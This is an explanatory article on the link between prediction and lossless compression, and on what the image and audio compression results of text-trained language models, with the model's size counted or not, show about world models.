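# What the compression performance of language models does and does not reveal about learned world models

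## How a predictor becomes a compressor

Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore the original exactly. ZIP files, PNG images and FLAC audio all use it. A language model is a program, nowadays a large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Information theory has linked prediction and compression since the 1940s. Any program that predicts data can also compress it, and better predictions produce smaller files.

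In *Language Modeling is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used models trained almost entirely on text to compress photographs and recorded speech. The compressed files were smaller than those produced by PNG and FLAC, not counting the size of the models. This could mean that the models have acquired some general understanding of the world, or that they are very good at picking up patterns in whatever data they receive. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know what a compressed file size measures.

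### Log loss and code length

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. The large models that Delétang and colleagues tested had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a token with probability 1/2, 10 bits for one with probability 1/1024, and zero for one with probability 1. The log loss is the average penalty over all tokens.

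The same quantity is the ideal length of a code. A code word of k bits takes up a share of 1/2ᵏ of all the room for code words, because no other code word may begin with the same k bits. Short code words are therefore expensive: a one-bit word for the letter e would use half of the room. The average message comes out shortest when each symbol's share of the room equals its probability, so that 1/2ᵏ = p and k = −log₂ p. Costs add up along a sequence, since the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities at each step:

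code length = −Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens) = −log₂ p(whole sequence)

Doubling the probability a model assigns to the token that occurs saves exactly one bit (He, 2026, *tufazip*). The standard training loss is the code length of the text divided by its number of tokens (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). Training a language model in the usual way therefore trains a compressor, even if no one uses it as one.

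### Arithmetic coding

Ideal code lengths are rarely whole numbers. A token with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but no code word is that short. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

Delétang and colleagues illustrate arithmetic coding with the message AIXI, written in an alphabet of A, I and X. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the three letters in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. It keeps the part for the letter that occurs, then divides that part in the same way using the model's probabilities for the next letter.

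| Letter | Probability, given the letters before | Interval kept | Ideal cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 1.15 |
| I | 0.6 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.74 |
| X | 0.35 | 0.2655 to 0.36 | 1.51 |
| I | 0.2 | 0.3222 to 0.3411 | 2.32 |

The last interval is 0.0189 wide, which is the product of the four probabilities, and −log₂ 0.0189 is about 5.7 bits. (The paper's appendix prints 0.3 for the second probability, but its own interval has the width that 0.6 gives.)

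The last step is to specify a place inside that interval in binary. Each binary digit halves the range, with 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. The digits 010101 give the range from 0.328125 to 0.34375, which extends above the interval. A seventh digit, 0, narrows the range to 0.328125 to 0.3359375, which fits inside the interval. The output, 0101010, takes seven bits, compared with 32 for the four letters stored as ordinary bytes.

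Seven bits is 1.3 more than 5.7, but the overhead is always less than two bits, however long the message is. For all but tiny files it is negligible, so the compressed size is effectively the model's summed log loss.

The decoder reverses the process. The number it receives lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. The decoder then runs the model on A, gets the next probabilities, and checks which part of that interval the number falls in. This only works if the decoder has an identical copy of the model, which is why it matters so much whether the model's own size is counted in the compressed size.

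### Limits on any compressor

Suppose a source produces data x with true probabilities ρ(x). Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy, H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(x) log₂ ρ(x). A compressor does not have ρ. It has a model's probabilities, ρ̂, and its average code length is

H(ρ) + Σ ρ(x) log₂ (ρ(x)/ρ̂(x))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. A model that treats the coin as fair uses 1 bit per toss, so the KL divergence is 0.53 bits per toss.

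We can compute both terms for the coin, but for photographs or English prose we see only their sum. A file that compresses to half its size might be close to its entropy, or a better model might halve it again. Poor compression therefore does not prove that a file lacks structure. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) gives the extreme example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with a simple password. A short program could produce the encrypted file, but without the password the file looks random and will not compress.

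*Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) shows by counting that no compressor can shorten every file, whatever probabilities it uses. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shortened every n-bit file would have to give two of them the same output, and the decoder could not tell which was meant. Fewer than 0.4% of files can shrink by even one byte. Every compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others, and it does well in practice only because real files are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all possible files. Success on photographs shows that the compressor's probabilities match some regularity in photographs, but not which regularity or how the compressor acquired it.

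### From compressor back to predictor

Any compressor can also be used as a predictor. One can append each candidate symbol to the text so far, measure how much the compressed length grows, and treat a growth of k bits as a probability of 1/2ᵏ. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, did something similar with gzip, a standard compression program with no learned parameters. gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with references to copies in the preceding 32 kilobytes. Barry primed it with Shakespeare and searched for the continuations that compressed best. The output was a mix of speaker names in capitals, broken lines of dialogue, phrases such as "Pray now", and nonsense.

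When computing time is limited, a good compressor may not yield a good predictor. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve order, meaning that inputs sorted alphabetically give outputs in the same order. One can build either from the other with the same error, up to an additive gap of 2. The order condition is necessary if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Modern cryptography assumes that they do, so the conversion may fail for compressors that do not preserve order. This problem does not affect language models, because they are already predictors and arithmetic coding preserves order.

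### In-context learning

Delétang and colleagues kept the parameters of their models fixed while compressing. The predictions still changed from token to token, because a language model computes each set of probabilities from the preceding tokens. When a model's predictions improve because of the data in its input, with its parameters unchanged, this is called in-context learning. For example, if an article mentions a village with an unusual name, the first mention may take dozens of bits to encode and the fifth hardly any. Some other compressors do change their parameters as they go. He's tufazip, for example, continues to train its network while it reads the file, and the decoder repeats the same training step by step.

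A text-trained model can predict pixels or sound samples well because of what its parameters retain from training, what it picks up from the preceding samples, or both. The compression rate (compressed size divided by original size, so lower is better) does not show how much each contributes.

### How compression came to stand for intelligence

Around 1950, Shannon also measured how well people predict text by having subjects guess a passage character by character. From their guesses, he estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The subjects used their knowledge of spelling, grammar and the passage's topic, so the experiment measured that kind of knowledge in bits.

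Ray Solomonoff supplied a theory of ideal prediction in 1964. His predictor averages over every predictor q that one can write as a computer program, and gives each a weight of 1/2 to the power ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Since q is part of the average, Solomonoff's predictor S can never do much worse than q on any data x:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The extra length, ℓ(q), stays the same however long the data runs. If a short program captures the process behind the data, S will soon predict nearly as well as that program. No computer can calculate S, but S gave researchers a precise sense in which finding short descriptions and predicting the future are the same task. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, later one of Delétang's co-authors, extended the idea from predicting to acting. He showed that an ideal agent in an unknown computable environment would assume that the shortest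 program consistent with its observations controls that environment. He named the agent AIXI, which is the source of the four-letter message.

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney (1999) proposed the compression ratio on a standard body of text as a practical alternative to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its written answers from a person's. The 2006 rationale gives the full argument. If a machine could compute the probability P of any string that people might write, including dialogues, it could reply to a question q by drawing each answer a with probability P(qa)/P(q). Its replies would then have the same distribution as human ones, so the judge could not tell them apart. The argument is sound for a perfect model of text, but it does not establish which abilities an imperfect model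 has gained, and every real compressor is still some way from perfect.

Mahoney deliberately limited the test to text because its aim was to evaluate language models, and he considered ideal compression of images and audio arguably even harder. The claim that text-trained models show understanding by compressing images therefore goes well beyond the original case for the test.

The Hutter Prize, which Hutter funds, has paid for progress on this task since 2006. Contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, and the size of the decompressor counts towards the total. Each one percent improvement earns €5,000. Vladimir Ivanov set the current record in July 2026 with a total of 100,424,672 bytes, or 10.0% of the original size. gzip reaches 32.3%. The organisers' rationale, given in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is that compressing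 data requires finding regularities in it, so the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia should "understand" all human knowledge (their quotation marks).

Large language models have not won the prize, because they are far too big for a file of this size. David Freelan's *cmix-obias*, which won five days before Ivanov's entry, combines older statistical compressors with small neural components, one of which has 23,002 bytes of weights. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file by the same kind of total. Tufazip, a program by He that uses a neural network as its only predictor, reached second place there in September 2026, at 105,388,353 bytes. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that tufazip needs two high-end graphics processors and about a week to compress or decompress the file, and that a dozen hybrid programs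 can beat its score.

### The argument under test

Some supporters of the Hutter Prize equate compression with understanding, a stronger claim than that it measures progress. In *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, the organiser Bowery (2023) quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin: "Compression is comprehension." In a later announcement, *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, Bowery (2024) describes scientists as "compressing" their datasets into world models.

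1. Compressing data well is the same thing as predicting it well.
2. Text-trained models compress images and sound well.
3. They can do so only by knowing something about what produced the data.
4. Such knowledge is a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules of what produces the data.
5. A model that has a world model understands, in a sense that matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

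Premise 1 is a theorem, though going back from compressor to predictor requires Pass's condition. It is as true of gzip as of the largest language model, so it cannot by itself show that a system understands anything. The other four premises are open to question. Premise 2 has to be tested by measurement, and the result depends on which compressors one compares and whether the model's size counts. Premise 3 depends mostly on the word "only". Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a program that learns this from the first few rows of a picture will save many bits on the rest without representing objects, light or cameras. Premise 4 has a similar gap, since a predictor might learn many statistical associations without representing states or rules. Premise 5 is open to question because a model could represent some part of the world accurately and still not use that representation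 when it answers a question or chooses an action.

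## How well text-trained models compress images and sound

Premise 2, that text-trained models compress images and sound well, rests largely on one table from Delétang and colleagues. Other groups have since repeated the measurement with newer models on colour photographs and CD-quality recordings, mostly with less favourable results. The results differ partly because each group converts pixels and sound samples into text differently.

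### From pixels and sound samples to text

Delétang and colleagues took one gigabyte each of text, images and speech. The text was enwik9, the Wikipedia file from the Hutter Prize. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, and the speech from LibriSpeech, roughly 1,000 hours of English audiobook recordings. They compressed all three with gzip, LZMA2 (a general-purpose method stronger than gzip, used in the program 7-Zip), PNG, FLAC and four large language models. Three of the models are Chinchilla models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, which DeepMind trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia and code. The fourth is Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

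Language models can take only a limited amount of input at once, so the researchers cut all the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes. A model compressed each chunk without access to the ones before it.

For images, each chunk was a patch of 32 by 64 pixels. The researchers converted it to grayscale, with one byte per pixel from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and laid the rows end to end. This keeps horizontal neighbours together but places vertical neighbours a whole row apart in the sequence. A patch covers only 1.4% of a 500 by 290 pixel photograph, which is often too little to contain a recognisable object.

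LibriSpeech stores 16,000 samples per second at two bytes each. Delétang and colleagues reduced each sample to one byte, so a chunk of 2,048 samples lasts 128 milliseconds. (They give 64 milliseconds, which would be correct for two-byte samples.) At a reading pace of 150 words a minute, an average word takes about 400 milliseconds, so a model compressing one chunk can make almost no use of what it has learned about English words. It can still use repetition in the sound. A voice with a pitch of 100 hertz repeats its waveform every 10 milliseconds, so a chunk may hold a dozen near-copies of the same wave.

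The researchers then wrote these bytes as text. A byte has 256 possible values, but ASCII, the basic character code, has only 128 characters, so they halved each byte, dropped the remainder, and wrote the result as an ASCII character. Brightness levels 200 and 201 both become 100, which is the letter d. To keep the compression lossless, they appended the remainders, one bit per byte, to the end of the compressed chunk.

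The researchers then ran the resulting string of 2,048 characters through the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A text tokenizer merges characters that often occur together in writing, so a few pixels that spell a common fragment become one token while their neighbours stay separate. The researchers had access only to the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so they rescaled those tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 before passing them to the arithmetic coder. A token outside the top 100 would have no code, and the appendix does not describe how the coder handles one.

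### The published rates

The table gives raw compression rates in percent. For the older programs it shows results both on the undivided gigabyte and on 2,048-byte chunks.

| Compressor | Data | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | undivided | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | undivided | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG | undivided | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | undivided | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
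| gzip | chunks | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
| LZMA2 | chunks | 62.4 | 38.2 | 100.0 |
| PNG | chunks | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
| FLAC | chunks | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | chunks | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla 1B | chunks | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla 7B | chunks | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 |
| Chinchilla 70B | chunks | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

On speech, all four language models beat every older program. On images, Chinchilla 1B does worse than PNG, but Chinchilla 70B compresses the files to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 57.9% for LZMA2, the best older program. Much smaller networks trained only on Wikipedia made the image files about twice as large as the originals. These rates all leave out the size of the model, which is about 140 gigabytes for Chinchilla 70B.

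The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 70B figures of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, both 4.6 points lower than in the table. The mismatch appears in both the first version that Delétang and colleagues posted and the later conference version. Later comparisons use the table's figures, as does the discussion below.

### The bit that bypasses the model

The dropped bit makes up one eighth of the data and is stored without any modelling, so it adds 12.5 percentage points to every rate for images and sound. With this procedure, even a model that perfectly predicted everything it received could not score below 12.5%.

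Chinchilla 70B compressed speech to 21.0% of its original size, or 1.68 bits per 8-bit sample. One bit of each sample bypasses the model and is counted in full, so the model compressed the other seven bits to 0.68, or 9.7% of their size. Images took 3.84 bits per pixel in total. Excluding the bit that bypasses the model, seven bits were compressed to 2.84, or 40.6% of their size.

The results on random bytes fit this reading. A model needs at least 7 bits for each random character, and the stored bit brings the total to 8, or 100%. Chinchilla 70B's 100.8% is close to that.

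The bypass probably makes the language models look slightly worse than they are. The lowest bit of each byte is nearly random in noisy material, so no program could compress it much. In silence or flat areas it is often predictable, which FLAC and PNG can exploit but the language models cannot. The tokenizer also hurts the models' compression, because they spread some of their probability over tokens that would split the same characters differently. The conversion to text may therefore explain part of a high compression rate, but a low rate is still good evidence that a model predicts the data well.

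### Weak competitors

PNG and FLAC are old formats that trade some compression for speed. PNG, from the 1990s, predicts each pixel from its neighbours to the left and above, then compresses the errors with the same method as gzip. FLAC, from 2001, predicts each sound sample as a weighted sum of the preceding samples and encodes the errors with a simple fixed scheme.

The table contains signs that the test did not suit PNG and FLAC. On undivided data, LZMA2 beats PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although it was not designed for either. On chunks, FLAC, an audio format, compresses photographs better than PNG does, so PNG is not a demanding standard for tiny grayscale patches. Delétang and colleagues tried to be fair in other respects. They counted file headers only once per dataset, since a header could otherwise outweigh the compressed chunk, and in the abstract they quote the better of the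 undivided and chunked results for both PNG and FLAC. But they included no modern image format and no neural network built for images.

Later work fills part of this gap. *Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang et al., 2024) presented LMCompress, a family of compressors that use a different large model for each kind of data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in 2025 as *Lossless data compression by large models*, with a supplement that adds comparisons with stronger compressors. JPEG XL, a hand-designed format completed in the 2020s, compressed a sample of ImageNet pictures to 39.0% of their original size, against 54.6% for PNG.

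Chinchilla's 48.0% comes from grayscale patches, so it is not directly comparable to JPEG XL's result on whole colour pictures. Using PNG as a rough common baseline, JPEG XL's files were 29% smaller than PNG's, and Chinchilla 70B's were 18% smaller. Some of the difference may be because whole colour pictures have more regularities for a format to exploit.

For sound, the supplement reports results from a rerun of the language-model method and from OptimFROG, a slow codec (a program that encodes and decodes audio) hand-designed for maximum compression. OptimFROG compressed three speech collections to 25.4%, 19.2% and 27.2% of their original size, and the language model compressed them to 24.6%, 19.6% and 26.3%. FLAC compressed them to between 35.5% and 41.3%. Most of the language model's lead over FLAC therefore disappears against a better audio codec. OptimFROG took about nine minutes on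 the first collection, and the language model took more than three hours.

### Colour photographs

The method needs the probabilities of a large number of tokens at every step, so groups outside the big laboratories repeat it with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two groups tried Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on standard sets of colour photographs. Each pixel in a colour image has three one-byte values, for red, green and blue.

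Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts*, used the settings of Delétang and colleagues with a different model. It compressed worse than PNG on all four of their image sets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression*, also report that the untuned method compresses considerably worse than the best codecs. Both groups then trained their models on images. The table below gives their results, converted to raw compression rates in percent. Kodak is a set of 24 photographs, and the two CLIC sets contain professional photographs and mobile phone pictures. DLPR is a neural network designed for lossless image compression.

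| Compressor | Kodak | CLIC professional | CLIC mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 54.4 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| JPEG XL | 35.9 | 32.9 | 29.5 |
| DLPR | 35.8 | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| Untuned Llama 3 8B, run by Du and colleagues | 60.5 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| Untuned Llama 3 8B, run by Chen and colleagues | 49.5 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3 8B tuned by Du and colleagues | 35.4 | 28.1 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3 8B tuned by Chen and colleagues | 35.4 | 29.4 | 26.0 |

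The two untuned runs used the same model but differ by 11 points on Kodak. The main reason is probably that the two groups presented the pixels differently. Chen and colleagues wrote each value as a number, such as "127", rather than as an ASCII character. Llama 3 treats each of these numbers as a single token, and they kept only the probabilities of the 256 tokens for 0 to 255. This avoids the dropped bit and may also help the model use what it has learned about the order of numbers. In ASCII, the values 126, 127 and 0 become a tilde and two invisible control characters, and nothing in ordinary text suggests that the first two are neighbours and the third is far away.

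The order of the colour values can also determine whether a text-trained model compresses images better than PNG. Chen and colleagues tested untuned Llama 3 on the 24 Kodak photographs with two arrangements. When the model processed the red, green and blue values as three separate sequences, it reached 56.9%, which is worse than PNG. When the three values of each pixel came one after another, it reached 49.5% and beat PNG, because it could use the red value to predict the green and blue ones. The paper describes its run of the earlier method as using separate colours, but the 49.5% in its main comparison comes from the arrangement that keeps each pixel's values together.

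The untuned model compresses far less well than JPEG XL in either arrangement. On these sets, JPEG XL's files are 27% to 37% smaller than those from the better of the two untuned runs.

### Recordings at full quality

A preprint by Li and colleagues supports the original finding for speech at one byte per sample. It reports compression rates for untuned Llama 3 8B of 22.5% on LibriSpeech and 24.9% on LJSpeech, a set of recordings by a single reader, compared with 31.0% and 31.2% for FLAC.

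They also halved the value of each byte and stored the discarded bits "independently", but did not state whether the reported rates include those bits. If the rates exclude them, the true rate on LibriSpeech would be 35.0%, and FLAC would compress the audio better. The rates probably include them, because the reported 22.5% is very close to the 23.1% that Delétang and colleagues found with a similar model and the same collection.

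Hardly anyone distributes music or speech at one byte per sample, because it sounds poor. CDs use two bytes (16 bits), and studios often use three. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) tested the method at all three sample sizes with Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 random chunks of 1,024 samples from each collection. They also trained much smaller networks, with about 90 million parameters, directly on audio. Their system, Trilobyte, splits each sample into bytes so that the vocabulary stays at 256. The table gives some of their results as raw rates in percent.

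| Recordings | Bits per sample | FLAC | Llama 2 7B, untuned | Trilobyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (SC09) | 8 | 105.3 | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| Beethoven piano sonatas | 8 | 59.2 | 75.2 | 12.6 |
| LibriSpeech | 16 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 47.4 |
| Bird calls (Birdvox) | 16 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 40.3 |
| Commercial music | 16 | 57.5 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| Commercial music | 24 | 61.3 | 93.5 | 67.6 |

In Long and colleagues' main comparison, Llama 2 lost to FLAC on every collection except the spoken digits, where FLAC made the files larger than the originals. They suggest that the clips may have been too short for FLAC. When they reduced the higher-quality collections to 8 bits as well, Llama 2 also beat FLAC on a library of sound effects. A larger, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did little better at 8 bits and often did worse.

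Since LibriSpeech was among the collections they reduced to 8 bits, this contradicts both earlier papers, in which a Llama model clearly beat FLAC on it. The newer test used chunks half as long, which gives the model less to adapt to, and may have converted bytes into text differently. FLAC's results also vary widely with how the data is prepared. On LJSpeech, its rate is 31.2% in the preprint by Li and colleagues, 41.3% in the journal supplement, and 59.2% in the 16-bit test by Long and colleagues. Until someone runs the competing versions on identical files, the speech result holds only for particular preparations of 8-bit sound.

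The number of bits per sample also affects networks trained on sound. Trilobyte's advantage over FLAC is very large on 8-bit piano music, moderate at 16 bits, and gone at 24. Long and colleagues think that much of the lowest byte in a 24-bit recording is inaudible noise, for which FLAC's simple scheme may be close to ideal. Knowledge about music doesn't help to predict noise, but cutting samples to 8 bits removes most of it, so a good predictor gains more on what is left.

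### What training on images and sound adds

All the strongest results come from models trained on the kind of data they compress. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (continued its training) on 64 megabytes of LibriSpeech, which is little more than an hour of speech at one byte per sample. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The rate fell from 22.5% to 16.5% on other LibriSpeech recordings, and from 24.9% to 16.1% on LJSpeech, which was not used in the fine-tuning.

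If these rates include the stored bit, the model's own share on LibriSpeech fell from 0.80 bits per sample to 0.32. Training on an hour of recordings lowered Llama 3's speech rate by 6 points, while increasing Chinchilla models from 1 to 70 billion parameters lowered theirs by 3.9 points. Llama 3 could quickly learn a lot about speech waveforms that text training had not taught it.

For their journal version, the team replaced the tuned Llama with bGPT, a 0.3-billion-parameter network trained on raw audio bytes. On the same three speech collections as OptimFROG, it reached 18.3%, 12.3% and 20.8%, well ahead of both OptimFROG and the untuned language model. A model can therefore compress sound well without being large or training on text. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small networks can also do well on several kinds of data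 at once if the training set includes all of them.

Li and colleagues see their results as support for the claim that better understanding leads to better compression, but they don't measure understanding separately. They assume that a model understands audio better after training on audio, and find that it compresses audio better. Any program that learns from examples would show the same improvement, including one that learned only how neighbouring samples vary together.

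The experiments on images allow a finer breakdown. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 800 high-resolution photographs and measured each change on Kodak:

| Arrangement of colours | Instruction in English | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | no | 56.9 | 49.4 |
| Separate | yes | 55.8 | 47.0 |
| Joint | no | 49.5 | 37.4 |
| Joint | yes | 47.9 | 35.4 |

The instruction was a short text explaining that every three values form one pixel of a flattened image and asking for the next pixel. With the colours kept together, the instruction lowered the untuned model's rate by 1.6 percentage points, while fine-tuning lowered the rate by at least 12. Keeping the colours together also lowered the rate far more than the instruction did. With all three changes, the model reached 35.4%, slightly better than JPEG XL and DLPR.

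Decoding one Kodak image took 273 seconds on eight graphics processors, compared with less than a tenth of a second for JPEG XL. More context did not always help. The best patch size was 16 by 16 pixels, and with patches of 32 by 32 the compression rate worsened from 35.4% to 43.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to language models' difficulty with long inputs.

Du and colleagues reached almost the same rates by a different method. They first compressed each photograph with a lossy codec, which discards fine detail, then gave the model the blurred version and had it predict the differences from the original. The model therefore had most of the picture's large-scale content before it made its first prediction. The new parts of the system had also been trained on ImageNet.

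Fine-tuning may alter a model so much that its training on text hardly matters any more. In *LUMI*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by keeping the language model's parameters fixed. They replaced the text tokenizer with a small trained interface, which converts the brightness, colour and position of each pixel into the kind of vector that the model normally receives for a token. The interface then converts the model's internal state into 256 probabilities, one for each possible value.

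Tian and colleagues report competitive compression rates on natural, medical and satellite images with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Networks appear to be able to process pixels usefully with parameters learned from text, once the input and output are in a suitable form. However, the interface that converts the input and output was trained on images, so some of the saving comes from that training.

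### Image GPT and the entropy bound

LMCompress has the lowest image rates in this literature, but they should be treated with caution. Li and colleagues used image GPT, which OpenAI trained on pictures, not text. The supplement gives a rate of 14.6% on a sample of CLIC photographs, compared with 31.2% for JPEG XL. A version with bGPT reached 28.6%, about twice image GPT's rate and in line with other groups' best results on similar pictures.

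It is unclear how the method is lossless. OpenAI built image GPT to work with a palette of 512 colours, whereas an ordinary colour image can contain more than 16 million. Li and colleagues could have encoded the nearest palette colour and then a correction, but the correction would take extra bits. They write that they compressed the red, green and blue values separately. Using each value as a palette number would lose nothing, but the model would then receive colours unrelated to those in the picture, which would make such a low rate surprising. Neither the preprint nor the journal supplement explains which method they used. Until someone reproduces the 14.6%, the 28.6% is a safer guide to what a model trained on images can do.

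The preprint also claims that this approach is "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound in a great scale". No lossless compressor can do this, because entropy is a lower limit for every method. LMCompress can only come closer to that limit than FLAC and PNG do. The supplement to *Lossless data compression by large models* itself gives the entropy as the minimum, apart from an overhead of two bits.

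## Counting the model's own size

The raw compression rates for language models leave out the size of the model, although the receiver needs the model to decode the files. If a program contained a copy of the gigabyte of ImageNet patches that Delétang and colleagues used, the sender could transmit the whole gigabyte as a single bit, meaning "print the copy". As a predictor, this program would give probability 1 to every pixel that occurs, so its log loss would be zero and its raw compression rate almost 0%. But it would have learned nothing about photographs and could not compress any others. If its size counted as part of the compressed file, the rate would rise to 100%.

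The Hutter Prize avoids this problem by counting the size of the decompressor. In statistics, the minimum description length (MDL) principle generalizes this approach. Under MDL, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data together. There are several ways to count the model's contribution to that total, and they lead to very different conclusions about neural networks.

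### Kolmogorov complexity

The ideal version of the principle uses the Kolmogorov complexity of the data x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : program p prints x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A lookup table achieves no compression by this measure, because its stored data count toward ℓ(p).

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and its compressibility is between that of the other two. If exactly 2,000 of its bits are 1s, an ideal code for that proportion needs about 7,219 bits.

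K(x) depends on the programming language, but its values in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, however long x is. The more serious difficulty is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Real compressors give only upper bounds on it, since a shorter program might exist.

### Two-part, universal and prequential codes

Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a practical method in 1978, as Grünwald and Roos (2019) recount in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*. Instead of searching all programs, one searches a limited family of models. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a model H and then the data D with its help:

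L(D) = min over H of [ L(H) + L(D | H) ]

L(D | H) is the code length from the first section, the summed log loss. Suppose D is a set of measured points and H is a curve fitted to them. A straight line is short to describe but leaves large errors to encode. With n points, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all of them, but its n coefficients take many bits. The shortest total code usually lies between these extremes. The lookup table is the extreme case in which L(D | H) is zero and L(H) is as large as the data. The adjusted compression rate, which adds the model's size to the compressed file, is the length of a two-part code divided by the size of the raw data.

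The weakness of two-part codes is that L(H) depends on how one writes the model down. For Grünwald's third sequence, the model is just the proportion of 1s. Stating how many of the 10,000 bits are 1s takes 13.3 bits, while storing the proportion as an ordinary 32-bit number takes 32.

A universal code removes this choice. It is a single code for a whole family of models, and on long data it does almost as well per symbol as the family's best member. Its regret is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the member that fits best in hindsight:

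regret = −log₂ P̄(x) − min over θ of [ −log₂ P(x | θ) ]

P̄ is the probability that the universal code gives to the data, and θ stands for the parameters of a member of the family. The code with the smallest worst-case regret, called normalised maximum likelihood, is

P̄(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y | θ̂(y))

where θ̂(x) are the parameters that fit x best and the sum runs over all possible data y of the same length. Its regret is log₂ of that sum, whatever data occur. A family that can fit many different datasets well has a large sum, so it pays a higher charge. For 10,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the charge comes to about 7 bits, and the third sequence takes 7,226 bits in all. In simple families, each parameter costs roughly half of log₂ n bits for n observations, however many bits a computer uses to store it. For a neural network, however, the sum would require fitting the network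 to every possible dataset.

Prequential codes (short for "predictive sequential") are also universal for many simple families, and they do work for networks. The model predicts each item using parameters fitted only to the items before it:

L(D) = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | θ̂(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

As with tufazip, the receiver repeats each update after decoding an item. For the coin, a good rule for estimating the probability of a 1 is to add ½ to the number of 1s so far and divide by the number of tosses so far plus 1. The first prediction is then ½, and after two 0s the probability of a 1 is 1/6. Without the added ½, it would be zero, and encoding a 1 in third place would take infinitely many bits. On the third sequence, this code also uses about 7 bits more than the ideal 7,219. The sender never transmits the proportion of 1s, but the early predictions are worse because they are based on only a few tosses.

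### Break-even points for text-trained models

Delétang and colleagues report adjusted rates based on a two-part code, with two bytes per parameter. At 140 GB, Chinchilla 70B turns one gigabyte of images into 14,048% of its original size. The table below gives their adjusted rates and, in the last two columns, the amount of data at which each model would catch up with PNG or FLAC. The break-even amount N follows from the model's size M and the two raw rates:

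N = M / (rate of PNG or FLAC − rate of the model)

| Model | Size (GB) | Images, adjusted (%) | Speech, adjusted (%) | Break-even with PNG (GB) | Break-even with FLAC (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 | 262.2 | 224.9 | never | 37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 1,453.4 | 1,423.1 | 169 | 194 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 14 | 1,454.7 | 1,423.6 | 200 | 209 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 | 1,022 | 1,505 |

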